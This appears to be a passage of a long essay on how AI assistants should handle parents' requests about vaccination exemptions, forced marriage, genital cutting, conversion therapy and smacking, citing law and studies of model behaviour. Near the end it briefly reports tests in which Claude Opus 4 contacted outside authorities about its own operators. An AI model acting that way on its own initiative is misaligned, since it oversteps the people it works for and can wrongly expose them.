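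Suppose the believing mother writes again after two pupils at her son's school have caught measles. She wants a letter insisting that his exemption lets him stay in class. Although her belief hasn't changed, the risk to him and to everyone he might infect has risen. The assistant should decline to write the letter. The letter would probably fail anyway, because health officials can usually exclude exempt pupils during an outbreak, and the Second Circuit has upheld such an exclusion in a chickenpox case.

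The assistant should say first that the MMR vaccine can still prevent measles if he is vaccinated within three days of exposure, and that she should phone his doctor today. If she still refuses the vaccine, it should tell her to ask about immune globulin, an injection of antibodies that can help if given within six days of exposure. If she has a baby at home who is at least six months old, the doctor may recommend an early MMR dose. The assistant could then write to the school to ask for lessons he can do at home and the date he may return.

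Keeping him out of class won't be enough if he sees the same children elsewhere. During South Carolina's outbreak, measles spread in households and churches as well as schools (McPhillips, 2025, *More than 2,000 measles cases reported in the US this year*). The assistant should therefore ask the mother to keep him away from services and family gatherings too, and to phone the clinic before taking him there if he develops a fever or rash, so that he doesn't expose newborns in the waiting room.

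## Marriage, bodily rites, conversion practices and discipline within the family

A classmate who catches measles never agreed to the risk, but a daughter who marries the man her father chose may have said yes. People disagree about whether she meant it and how hard her family may press her. If she freely agrees, the marriage is her own choice and an outsider has little reason to object. A baby can't consent to circumcision, so the dispute there is about why people accept some rites and condemn others.

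### How British law tells arranged from forced marriage

In an arranged marriage, the families take the lead but the couple decide whether to marry. According to the UK government's *Multi-agency statutory guidance for dealing with forced marriage and multi-agency practice guidelines*, an arranged marriage becomes a forced one if there is any coercion, including financial or emotional pressure. In *Seminar on forced marriages*, a speech he gave as a High Court judge, Munby (2009) said that arranged marriages deserve respect and support, but that no religious or cultural reason can justify a forced one.

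English judges once defined duress much more narrowly, as fear of immediate danger to life, limb or liberty. Department of Justice Canada's *Annotated Bibliography on Comparative and International Law relating to Forced Marriage* describes *Singh v Singh* (1971), in which a 17-year-old Sikh girl went through a civil ceremony with a man she had not met before the wedding. She then refused the religious ceremony and asked for an annulment, saying she had acted out of duty to her parents and Sikh custom. The court refused because it found no evidence that anyone had overborne her will.

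*Hirani v Hirani*, about a decade later, changed the test. A 19-year-old Hindu woman lived with and depended financially on her parents, who told her they would stop supporting her unless she married a man she had never met. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* explains that the appeal judges annulled the marriage, asking whether the pressure had destroyed "the reality of consent". In a 2006 case, a judge found duress where a family had kept a young woman in Pakistan without her passport and her parents had threatened to kill themselves if she refused to marry. *NS v MI*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 4PB, notes that the test is subjective and depends partly on the relationship between the people involved.

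A subjective test is fair to the daughter, because words that one young woman laughs off may terrify another, but it is hard for an outsider to apply. The Family Law Reports (2011) describe a case in which a mother who spoke no English had signed an English statement supporting the husband. Her solicitor had prepared it with the bride's father as translator, and the judge ignored it. An assistant that learns about a daughter's wishes only from her father is in a similar position to the solicitor.

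The criminal law of England and Wales forbids using "violence, threats or any other form of coercion" to make someone marry. Since 27 February 2023 it has also been an offence to do anything intended to make a child marry before turning 18, even without pressure. The maximum sentence is seven years. Under this rule, a frightened girl does not have to prove what her parents said to her. The rule also criminalises parents who help a willing 17-year-old marry a few months early, which someone who favours wide toleration could fairly call excessive.

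Britain has counts of reported cases but no reliable estimate of how common forced marriage is. The Forced Marriage Unit (2026), run jointly by the Home Office and the Foreign Office, gave tailored help in 406 cases in 2025, of which 391 concerned forced marriage and 15 genital mutilation. The victim was under 18 in 163 cases, and 16 or 17 in 76 of those. The total for 2024 was 240, but the Unit has since widened the category, so the increase doesn't show that more families are forcing marriages. Karma Nirvana's *2023 Forced Marriage Unit statistics* mentions that the Home Office asked two universities to study whether anyone could estimate the true number. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization and its partners, estimates that 22 million people worldwide were living in forced marriages in 2021, using a narrow definition that left out many child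 marriages.

### Four requests from the father

The father of the 17-year-old first asks for a friendly message introducing her to the suitor. If he lives in England and wants the wedding this year, even that message would be part of an offence, whether or not the ceremony is legally binding. The assistant should decline and explain why, since he may not know that the law changed.

Suppose instead that he is thinking of a wedding after she turns 18, or that they live somewhere with a lower minimum age. An introduction is then acceptable under all of the main views. Someone who put the daughter's interests first would ask whether she wants to meet the man, and perhaps whether the meeting could wait until after her exams.

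The views first differ over his next request, a persuasive letter. The harm threshold allows it as long as she can safely refuse. On the child's-interests view, the assistant should first suggest that he ask what she wants, because a one-sided letter gives a dependent teenager a poor basis for deciding. On the contribution view, the assistant should first ask him what happens if she says no, and the letter should tell her that she may refuse. Kukathas and Galston would both leave the father free to write it.

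In the letter, he can say why he admires the young man and what marriage has meant in his own life. According to IKWRO's *Forced marriage*, a guide from a women's rights organisation in London, emotional pressure includes making someone feel she is dishonouring her family, or believe that her relatives may fall ill if she doesn't marry. The letter about a dying grandmother comes very close to this, even if she really is dying.

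The father could answer that he is only telling his daughter the truth, because relatives will gossip if she refuses. Predicting what others will do is different from threatening to do it oneself, but under the *Hirani* test a prediction can also overbear someone's will. The assistant could suggest he write that he will stand by her whatever the relatives think. If he won't, that is some evidence that she isn't free to refuse.

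His third request is for a letter warning that he will cut her off. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969) that a proposal is a threat rather than an offer if it would leave someone worse off than in the normal and expected course of events. A 17-year-old normally expects to live at home, so warning her that she will lose her home is a threat. The *Hirani* parents may have owed their adult daughter nothing by law, but she too had good reason to expect their support. A father who tells a financially independent daughter of 30 that he won't pay for a wedding he disapproves of is only withholding a gift, and the assistant could help him say so politely.

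Most of the views imply that the assistant should refuse the third request, to draft the father's threat. The threat makes it likely that his daughter will enter a marriage she doesn't want, which is a serious harm, so the harm threshold rules out helping, as do the child's-interests and contribution views. Galston would refuse because the daughter would have no real chance of leaving, and Okin would agree. Kukathas is the exception and would let the father make the threat, though he wouldn't require anyone to draft it.

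Finally, the father asks how to track her phone without her knowing, so that he can see whom she meets. Secретly tracking her to enforce a marriage is controlling behaviour, which the British guidance treats as domestic abuse between relatives aged 16 or over. It could also reveal a visit to a solicitor or a refuge. This differs from the open location sharing that many parents and teenagers use for safety, which is unobjectionable. Even Kukathas has a reason to object to the secret tracking, because his toleration depends on people being able to leave. An assistant that reached this point should decline, and should reconsider whatever it had agreed to write earlier in the conversation.

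An assistant should also be careful about the alternatives it offers. The UK government warns that mediation and family counselling can put a victim of forced marriage in danger, so suggesting that an uncle or a respected imam step in could do harm, even though this often helps in other family quarrels. If the father has mentioned any threat, the assistant shouldn't help him arrange a family meeting to settle the matter.

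### If the daughter is the one asking

Suppose the daughter is 19 and writes that she will marry the man mainly to please her parents. Marrying from duty isn't the same as marrying under duress, and many adults make major decisions partly for their families. The assistant can ask whether she would feel able to refuse and what she still wants to know about him, then help her with the wedding. Telling her she is a victim would be insulting if she isn't one. She is now an adult making a choice that mainly affects herself, so the view that puts a child's interests first no longer applies.

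A 17-year-old girl in England can't lawfully marry, even if she wants to. The assistant should tell her this, and that anyone arranging a wedding for her before she turns 18 may be committing an offence.

If a user doesn't want to marry the man her family has chosen, the usual advice to talk to her parents could be dangerous. British officials follow a "one chance" rule because they may get only one chance to speak to a victim. The rule suits an AI assistant too, since the user may have only ten minutes on a borrowed phone. She may not have told anyone else, as only 58 of the Forced Marriage Unit's 406 cases in 2025 came from victims themselves.

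The assistant's first answer should therefore tell her that she is entitled to refuse, that the Forced Marriage Unit can advise her, and that she should call the police if she is in immediate danger. It should also tell her that she can apply to a family court for a forced marriage protection order, which a judge can make before her family hears about it. Anyone who breaks the order can go to prison for up to five years, according to the UK government's *Forced marriage*. The assistant should ask whether anyone else reads her messages before it suggests keeping a record of what has happened. If she mentions a sudden family trip abroad, it should tell her to get help before she travels, because officials have fewer ways to help her once she has left.

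### Cutting girls and circumcising boys

British officials define female genital mutilation as the removal of any part of a girl's external genitals, or "other injury" to them, for non-medical reasons, according to the Forced Marriage Unit's guide to its statistics. The definition covers everything from infibulation, which narrows the vaginal opening by cutting and closing the labia, to a pinprick that removes no tissue. Opponents of the practice usually call it mutilation, while "cutting" is the more neutral word. Circumcision removes a boy's foreskin, and Jewish and Muslim parents generally regard it as a religious duty.

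In April 2010 the bioethics committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which Diekema then chaired, published *Ritual Genital Cutting of Female Minors*. The committee opposed every form of cutting that could harm a girl, but suggested that the law might let doctors offer a "ritual nick" to families who would otherwise send a daughter abroad for something much worse. It noted that the nick was far less extensive than newborn circumcision. A Seattle hospital had considered a similar compromise for Somali families in the 1990s and dropped it after protests. The Academy withdrew the statement about a month later and told its members not to offer the nick.

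Two years later a court in Cologne sought consistency in the opposite way. A doctor had circumcised a four-year-old Muslim boy at his parents' request, and the boy bled badly enough to need hospital treatment. The judges held that the operation was a bodily injury that the parents' consent could not justify, because it changed the boy's body permanently and he could have decided for himself later. This reasoning is close to Feinberg's argument for an open future. They acquitted the doctor because the law had been unclear. Jewish and Muslim groups protested, and in December 2012 the German parliament passed a law that lets parents consent to a circumcision if the person performing it follows proper medical practice and the operation would not endanger the child's welfare.

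Critics say that familiarity explains why it is a crime to nick a girl's genitals without removing anything but legal to circumcise a boy, which removes healthy tissue. Munby came close to admitting this in *Re B and G*, a 2015 family case. He held that any form of female genital mutilation is significant harm and that circumcision must be as well, since it is more invasive than the mildest forms of cutting. He allowed circumcision only because society still treats it as part of reasonable parenting. Doctors have accused one another of the same bias. When the Academy concluded in 2012 that circumcision's benefits outweigh its risks, a group of mostly European doctors said the conclusion reflected how common the practice is in America. The Academy's experts replied that Europeans were just as influenced by being used to uncircumcised men.

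Those who defend treating female genital cutting differently from male circumcision can cite medical evidence as well as familiarity. *Female genital mutilation and obstetric outcome* (2006), a World Health Organization study of about 28,000 births in six African countries, found that babies of infibulated women were 55% more likely to die around the time of birth than babies of uncut women. For the least extensive of the three types of cutting it compared, the increase was 15%, which could have been due to chance. Male circumcision somewhat lowers the risk of urinary infections, and the American Academy of Pediatrics estimated that serious early complications occur in about 1 in 500 newborns. Defenders of the distinction also argue that female cutting often serves to control girls' sexuality, and that allowing a legal nick would make worse cutting harder to detect.

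These are good reasons to treat infibulation and circumcision differently. They do less to explain why the nick should be treated differently from circumcision, since the nick causes less physical injury. Kavita Arora and Allan Jacobs argued in *Female genital alteration* (2016) that liberal states should tolerate procedures with no lasting effect. The reply about enforcement seems the best answer to such comparisons, because a doctor who performs a nick cannot know whether relatives will later have the girl cut more severely. This is a practical reason, however, and it would weaken if somebody showed that offering the nick prevents worse cutting.

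An assistant can help parents arrange a lawful circumcision. It should suggest a trained practitioner and pain relief, and mention once that the result is permanent and that the boy could decide for himself later. For a Jewish family, waiting means missing the traditional eighth day, so the assistant shouldn't press the point. In some Orthodox communities, the circumciser sucks blood from the wound by mouth, which has given some babies herpes and killed some of them. The assistant should explain this risk and suggest suction through a sterile tube instead, which many rabbis accept.

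The assistant should decline to help with any genital cutting of a girl, including a nick, which American federal law names explicitly. It can help the family plan a naming feast or a coming-of-age ceremony without cutting. If the user is a mother whose relatives are pressing her to have her daughter cut, the assistant can help her refuse.

### Conversion practices with minors

Conversion practices try to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. They once included electric shocks and drugs that caused nausea, but today they mostly consist of talk. Parents may ask an assistant for a programme of prayers and conversations meant to stop their son from being attracted to boys.

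In *Parent-Initiated Sexual Orientation Change Efforts With LGBT Adolescents* (2018), Caitlin Ryan and colleagues surveyed 245 young adults. Among those whose parents had never tried to change their orientation, 22% had attempted suicide, compared with 48% of those whose parents had tried and 63% of those whose parents had also sent them to a therapist or religious leader. The differences are large, but the participants weren't a random sample and were recalling their teens. Parents who try to change a child's orientation may also reject the child in other ways, and some may seek help because the child is already suicidal.

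Later studies used better samples but did not settle the question. John Blosnich and colleagues (2020) analysed a national probability sample of about 1,500 American adults from sexual minorities and found more suicidal thoughts and attempts among those who had gone through conversion therapy. Paul Sullins (2022) reanalysed the survey, counted only the suicidal thoughts and attempts that came after the therapy began, and reported no increase. Other researchers disputed his method. Nobody can run a trial that assigns teenagers to conversion therapy, so the size of the effect will probably stay uncertain.

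The evidence that conversion therapy has benefits is much weaker than the evidence that it does harm. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in the US Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), cited the American Psychological Association's finding of "no empirical evidence" that therapy in childhood changes adult orientation. She also listed harms that former patients report, including depression, self-hatred and loss of faith. Under Feinberg's maxims, harm can count against a practice with so little value even if the harm isn't very probable.

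Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy, wanted to help young clients who said they hoped to reduce same-sex attraction or feel at ease with their bodies. A 2019 state law forbade this, with fines of up to $5,000 and the possible loss of a licence, as CBS News' *Supreme Court rules against Colorado's conversion therapy ban on First Amendment grounds* reports. On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for her by eight votes to one, with Justice Jackson dissenting. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her therapy is speech even if the state calls it treatment, and that the law discriminated between viewpoints because it let her affirm a client's identity but not help the client try to change it.

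The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested, because the justices sent the case back for lower courts to apply a much stricter test, and Chiles had not challenged the ban on physical methods. Justice Elena Kagan added that a law that restricted counsellors' speech without favouring one side would raise a harder question. Still, the decision casts doubt on many of the full or partial bans that Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026) counts in 27 states. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* criticises the ruling for weakening states' power to protect children from harmful therapy.

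Gorsuch's best argument is that medical opinion changes. In 1952 American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder, and on Colorado's reasoning a state could then have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients. This is a serious warning against letting officials enforce a consensus, but it doesn't show that today's consensus is wrong. An assistant still has to answer the parent using the evidence available now.

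The case matters here because an assistant's help also consists of words. The ruling rejects the idea that a state may treat talk as mere conduct, so an American law that forbade assistants to discuss changing orientation might face the same objection. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, said she was not yet prepared to hold that such output is speech. Either way, the First Amendment limits governments, so it doesn't oblige a company's assistant to say anything. Colorado had conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. An assistant is in much the same legal position as a life coach, so it can do harm by giving that advice without breaking any law.

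Under the harm threshold, the suicide figures are probably reason enough for an assistant to decline to help with the parents' programme, since no benefit offsets the risk. It can explain what their faith teaches about sex, and help them write to their son about that teaching and tell him that he still has a home. If the son himself asks for help living by his church's teaching on chastity, the assistant can give it. It should tell him that nobody has shown that therapy can change whom he is attracted to, and ask whether he is safe and whether anyone is pressuring him. Wide toleration supports much of this help, because living by a teaching is different from trying to change whom one is attracted to.

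### Physical punishment

Some Christian parents cite the biblical proverb that whoever spares the rod hates his son. In *Spanking and child outcomes* (2016), Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor combined 75 studies covering about 161,000 children. They tried to count only open-handed smacks on the bottom or limbs and exclude harsher violence. Spanking was associated with worse results on 13 of 17 outcomes, including aggression, mental health problems and poorer relationships with parents.

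The average difference was about a third of a standard deviation. Converted to a correlation, this means spanking accounts for under 3% of the variation between children. A small average effect can still matter when so many parents spank, but a mother can infer little from it about her own child.

The main dispute is over cause. Children who behave badly are punished more, so spanking would be associated with bad behaviour even if it did no harm. Robert Larzelere and colleagues showed in 2010 that a common method of correcting for this makes grounding, and even psychotherapy, look harmful too. Gershoff and colleagues responded in 2018 with a study of about 12,000 American children. They matched children whose parents had spanked them at five with similar children whose parents had not, and the spanked children behaved somewhat worse at six and eight. Matching accounts only for the differences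 researchers measured, so this strengthens the case that spanking causes bad behaviour but doesn't prove it. In *Physical punishment and child outcomes* (2021), Anja Heilmann and colleagues reviewed 69 studies that followed children over time. They found that behaviour problems tended to increase after physical punishment and that no study linked it to lasting improvement.

Studies that include non-Western families have found similar links, although parents from places where nearly everyone smacks may say the findings reflect Western families. Jennifer Lansford and colleagues (2005) studied families in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. Where physical discipline was common, its link with aggression and anxiety was weaker but still present. Jorge Cuartas and colleagues (2025) pooled 195 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found worse results for children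 who were physically punished on 16 of 19 outcomes. Familiarity may reduce the effect on a child, but there is little sign that it makes the practice beneficial.

A single smack falls well below Diekema's threshold, but Taylor thinks a law may forbid it. An assistant can answer a mother who quotes the proverb about the rod and asks how hard to hit her four-year-old without settling this disagreement. It shouldn't tell her how to hit him, because the evidence points towards harm and other methods work at least as well. It can tell her that some believers read the rod literally and others read it as a shepherd's tool for guiding sheep, and it can offer a plan for tantrums that keeps the firmness she wants. If she lives in Scotland or Wales, it should add that smacking is illegal there. If she mentions a belt or bruises, the risk is no longer small. The assistant should then tell her plainly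 that she must stop, and it should help her find someone to call when she is close to losing her temper.

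## What an assistant can know, how models behave, and when to alert someone

A mother who asks an assistant how hard to smack her son may not mention that he is also hit with a belt, and the assistant has no other way to find out. It hears from only one member of the family, can't examine the child, and usually can't check what it is told. Someone could accept a clear limit on accommodating religious and traditional practices and still doubt that an assistant can tell when a family has reached it.

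### One person's account

*TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, describes requests with "third-party stakes", in which someone else bears the consequences and the assistant knows about that person only from the user. One example is a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour. In another kind of request, the user will send the text immediately and unchanged, so the assistant never sees what happens to it. The father's letter to his 17-year-old daughter about marriage has both features. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) calls someone in her position a non-user, a person who doesn't operate the assistant but is involved in some other way, such as being described by a user. She is a non-user in her father's conversation and a user in her own, and the assistant could easily reach opposite conclusions about the family in the two conversations.

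A user's account can overstate or understate a danger. Suppose a divorced father writes that his former wife, a Jehovah's Witness, will let their son die rather than accept blood, and he asks for help writing a statement to child protection. He may be right, but she may have decided since September 2026 to accept red cells, or he may be exaggerating because he wants custody. The assistant can help him write down what he has seen and heard himself, with dates, and state his fears separately.

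Some facts matter whether or not the assistant trusts the user. Weeks of thirst and weight loss can be signs of diabetes no matter who reports them, and a letter refusing blood transfusions for a dying child has the same effect whatever the mother's reasons. The assistant can also ask questions. A parent may lie, but many will answer honestly, and some won't have considered the question before.

How sure an assistant needs to be depends on what it does next, so it may know enough to warn a parent but far too little to accuse one. A father who reads an unnecessary sentence about diabetes loses a few seconds. An unjustified refusal is worse for him, and an unjustified report to the police could separate him from his children for months.

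### How models weigh patients' wishes

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to three models and five physicians. Seven cases concerned refusal of treatment and six informed consent. The researchers measured agreement with the physicians' majority answer by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

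A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 is agreement no better than chance. Gemini 1.5 matched the physicians on 22 of the 44 cases, for a kappa of 0. Llama 3.1 scored 0.14 and GPT-4o scored 0.32. The models agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.73, so they seem to have made the same mistakes, if their disagreements with the physicians were mistakes.

In one published example, a nine-year-old broke her elbow at school and her teacher brought her to hospital. She needed surgery, but it wasn't urgent. Gemini answered that the surgeon could proceed because the operation was in her best interest. It deferred too little to the family by overlooking her parents' consent entirely. When the researchers asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", it answered correctly, but that question pointed to the answer.

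Rewording of this kind raised agreement to 38–40 of the 44 cases. Mugu and colleagues kept revising until further changes resolved no more disagreements, then scored the models on the same cases, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. Newer models have also replaced all three. The useful finding is that a model may have learned the rule about parental consent and still fail to apply it unless somebody mentions consent.

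*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and used a better method. The researchers wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and labelled each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each of four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Holding a psychiatric patient against his will, for instance, promotes his safety and violates his autonomy. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once. The researchers worked out which weights on the four values best predicted each model's or physician's choices, and converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

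Autonomy had a 43.7% share in the physicians' pooled profile. Eight models fell within the range of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%. The exact shares are unreliable. When other physicians relabelled the options, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The order of the models by distance from the physicians was much more stable.

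An assistant that gave autonomy so little weight might serve the adult Witness badly when she wants her own refusal in writing. The study doesn't show how such an assistant would treat her refusal on behalf of her six-year-old, because autonomy here means the patient's control over her own care, and the girl has hardly any. The study's forced choice also excludes the responses that matter most for an assistant, such as writing part of a letter or asking a question first.

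Chandak and colleagues found that models were much more consistent than physicians as a group. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, while in 24 of the 50 cases neither option was chosen by more than 70% of the physicians. Models usually mentioned the values on both sides before choosing, which made their decisions sound more open than they were. This supports the worry that one popular assistant would give the same judgement to a very large number of families.

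It does less to support the worry that all assistants would share that judgement, because the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave 60 short ethics cases to five models, which split on 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. In 13 of those splits, only Llama-3-8B, a small and rather old model, gave a different answer, so the leading systems agreed more than the total suggests. The cases had no official right answers, and their median length was 18 words, far less than most parents would write. Differences among models also help a parent only if she consults more than one.

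Unlike these studies, *MedEthicEval* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model notices that a request is wrong when the user doesn't say so. It used 236 queries that breached Chinese medical ethics, some of them disguised. The six models, all now outdated, missed the breach entirely in 22% to 31% of cases. All six scored lowest when the query dwelt on the benefits of the unethical choice. The father who explains how happy the marriage will make his daughter is doing the same, probably without meaning to.

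### When a frightened parent insists

Parents sometimes push for an answer that a careful doctor wouldn't give. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) sent 300 questions about sick children to three open models. Some questions came from real exchanges with doctors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others that added urgency, money troubles or complaints about disclaimers. A program scored the safety of each answer from 0 to 15 by searching for set phrases.

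The models averaged between 9.70 and 10.39, and all three did slightly better under pressure. This is mild evidence that models don't easily give an improper diagnosis when a parent insists. The size of the pressure effect is uncertain because the paper gives the number of pressured questions as 150 in one place and 30 in another.

Zolfaghari also concluded that the largest model was the least safe, which looks like an error. The 70-billion-parameter Llama failed to return an answer in 24 of its 300 attempts because of service limits, and each failure counted as a score of zero. Without those failures, its average would rise from 9.70 to about 10.5, the highest of the three models. Zolfaghari reported that no answer in 900 attempts recognised an emergency. A fault in the scoring seems likelier than a complete failure, because the models had instructions to send parents to emergency care when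 necessary, and words such as "urgent" were enough to earn the points.

The scoring also gives a model points for telling parents to see a doctor and for phrases such as "I am not a doctor", whether or not they are useful. An assistant that hedged every answer about a mild ear infection would score well, although that is over-refusal. None of the pressure was religious, and nobody told the models that a doctor's treatment was forbidden. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a parent who has already seen the doctor and wants help refusing the treatment.

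### Family duty and religion in everyday advice

Models may also defer too little to a family's customs. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas and presented them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as if from users in ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). He compared the ratings with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as divorce and obedience.

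The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist. On arranged marriage, the advice was about 1.8 points more individualist, but this is weak evidence of a serious failure to respect traditional families. In the dilemma, the user's family wants the marriage and the user feels nothing for the match. Someone in that position needs advice that takes those feelings seriously, even if most of their neighbours would disagree. The comparison is also loose, because the survey question behind it was about divorce.

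In one of the ten dilemmas, the user has found out that a close relative is causing "real and ongoing harm" to people outside the family. Reporting it could stop the harm but would ruin the relative and shame the rest of the family. The paper's list of exceptions implies that answers here also leaned individualist, but the scale doesn't show how often a model advised the user to go to the police. "Individualist" is an odd word for reporting a relative to protect strangers, since the person doing it is putting others first. The survey question for this dilemma was whether children should learn obedience, which measures something different.

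*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 150 everyday questions about topics such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. Another model checked each answer for any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. Only about 8% of answers had one. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, people on average thought that religion might come up in an answer to such questions.

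The gap is partly a product of the design, because Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. They also contradict themselves about where religion appears, reporting higher scores for grief in one passage and listing grief among the lowest in another. Still, 8% is low for such an easy test, and a widower who prays every day might reasonably find the advice inadequate.

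Leaving religion out is a milder fault than arguing against it. The users in this test hadn't mentioned a faith, so the results don't show whether a model would help someone who had. A religious suggestion isn't always safe, either. Bringing in an imam may comfort a grieving father but endanger a girl whose family is forcing her to marry.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies keeps the practice the same and changes only who bears the harm, and no other published test seems to either. That comparison would answer the question most directly. A researcher could ask a model for help refusing a blood transfusion, keeping the wording, faith and medical risk the same and varying only whether the patient is the user, her 17-year-old or her six-year-old.

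An average score can't show whether an assistant distinguishes adults' refusals for themselves from parents' refusals for small children. If a study tests equal numbers of each, an assistant that writes 95% of the adults' refusals and 5% of the parents' gets the same 50% average as one that ignores the difference and writes half of each. But the second assistant leaves half the adults without help and helps endanger half the children.

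Mitsuyama and colleagues suggest a suitable method for future work, building pairs of cases that differ in one sensitive attribute. For family practices, each parental refusal should also have a religious and a secular version, to check whether assistants meet Diekema's demand that parents whose children face the same risk be treated the same way. The scoring would have to recognise partial help, such as writing a letter but leaving out its most dangerous sentence. Until someone runs such a test, claims that assistants defer too much or too little to religious parents rest mostly on anecdotes and studies of other questions.

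### What clinicians must report

Doctors face similar uncertainty about what goes on at home, but every American state requires them, along with teachers and certain other professionals, to report suspected child abuse or neglect. They need reasonable suspicion rather than proof, because an agency will then investigate. Some states require everyone to report. These laws apply to people, not programs, but they might bind an employee who reads a conversation that a program has flagged.

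Since 2015 England and Wales have had a narrower duty for female genital mutilation. Teachers and health and social care professionals must tell the police if a girl under 18 says someone has cut her, or if they see physical signs of it. A suspicion that her family is planning it doesn't trigger this duty, though other safeguarding rules may apply. An assistant talking to the girl's father has neither her own account nor physical signs, the only evidence that triggers the duty.

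The American threshold produces many reports that do not end in a finding of maltreatment. *Child Maltreatment 2022*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports that agencies looked into the cases of about 3.1 million children that year and found about 559,000 to be victims. That is fewer than one in five, even though many of the reports came from people who had met the child. Some of the other children were probably victims too, but nobody could prove it.

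The duty to protect people from a dangerous patient comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

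California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the victim, call the police or do something else. Justice Mathew Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice William Clark dissented, fearing that patients would stop confiding in therapists or avoid them altogether, and that more people would get hurt as a result.

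Some evidence supports Clark's fear. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duties to warn at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so a single comparison of states can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting increases safety.

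*Tarasoff* fits a few family cases quite well. The father who writes that he will kill his daughter if she runs away with another man has threatened serious violence against an identifiable person. *Tarasoff* fits the Witness mother's case badly, because she threatens nobody and the surgeons already know what she wants. A therapist also has training, usually knows the patient's name and history, and can arrange to see him again. An assistant may not know whether it is talking to a real father or to a novelist writing about one.

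### What developers tell the police

*Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI handles users who seem to be planning to harm others. Its systems send the conversations they detect to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

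A shooting in Canada raised doubts about this policy. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged her account the previous June because of conversations about gun violence. Some employees wanted to tell the police. The company banned the account but didn't report her, because it decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan. She later opened a second account.

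OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had changed its procedure. Specialists in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases, and reviewers may refer a case even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. The company also promised Canadian police a direct contact. It said it would have referred the account under the new rules.

The change is understandable, but one terrible case is a poor guide to where the threshold should be. It is now widely known that OpenAI didn't report that user, but nobody can count the others who wrote similar things in 2025 and hurt no one. A lower threshold will send the police to some of them. OpenAI's criteria also concern violence, so they would probably cover the father who threatens to kill his daughter, but not parents who pray over a dying child.

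The law sometimes requires a report. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. A strict duty works better for this material than for a parent's story, partly because an image is usually much clearer evidence.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to basically rule out whistleblowing on its own initiative for now, because its judgement isn't good enough yet and mistakes would do serious harm. The *Claude Opus 4* system card (May 2025) describes tests in which the model, given access to email and instructions to act boldly, sometimes wrote to outside authorities about apparent wrongdoing by the people it was working for. The constitution's rule doesn't cover what Anthropic's staff may do when they see a threat.

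Alerting a relative can be worse than alerting the police. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that notify a parent if a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. That makes sense for most families, but if a 17-year-old writes that she would rather die than marry the man her father has chosen, alerting her father could be the most dangerous response. A reviewer should check whether the parent is causing the distress before anyone sends such an alert.

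The police aren't safe for everyone either. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, includes the case of an undocumented Afghan girl held by traffickers in Tehran. Telling her to contact the transit police is formally correct, since she has a right to protection, but they might detain her because she has no legal status. An assistant that contacted the police without asking her could put her in the same danger.

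### Why most alerts would be false

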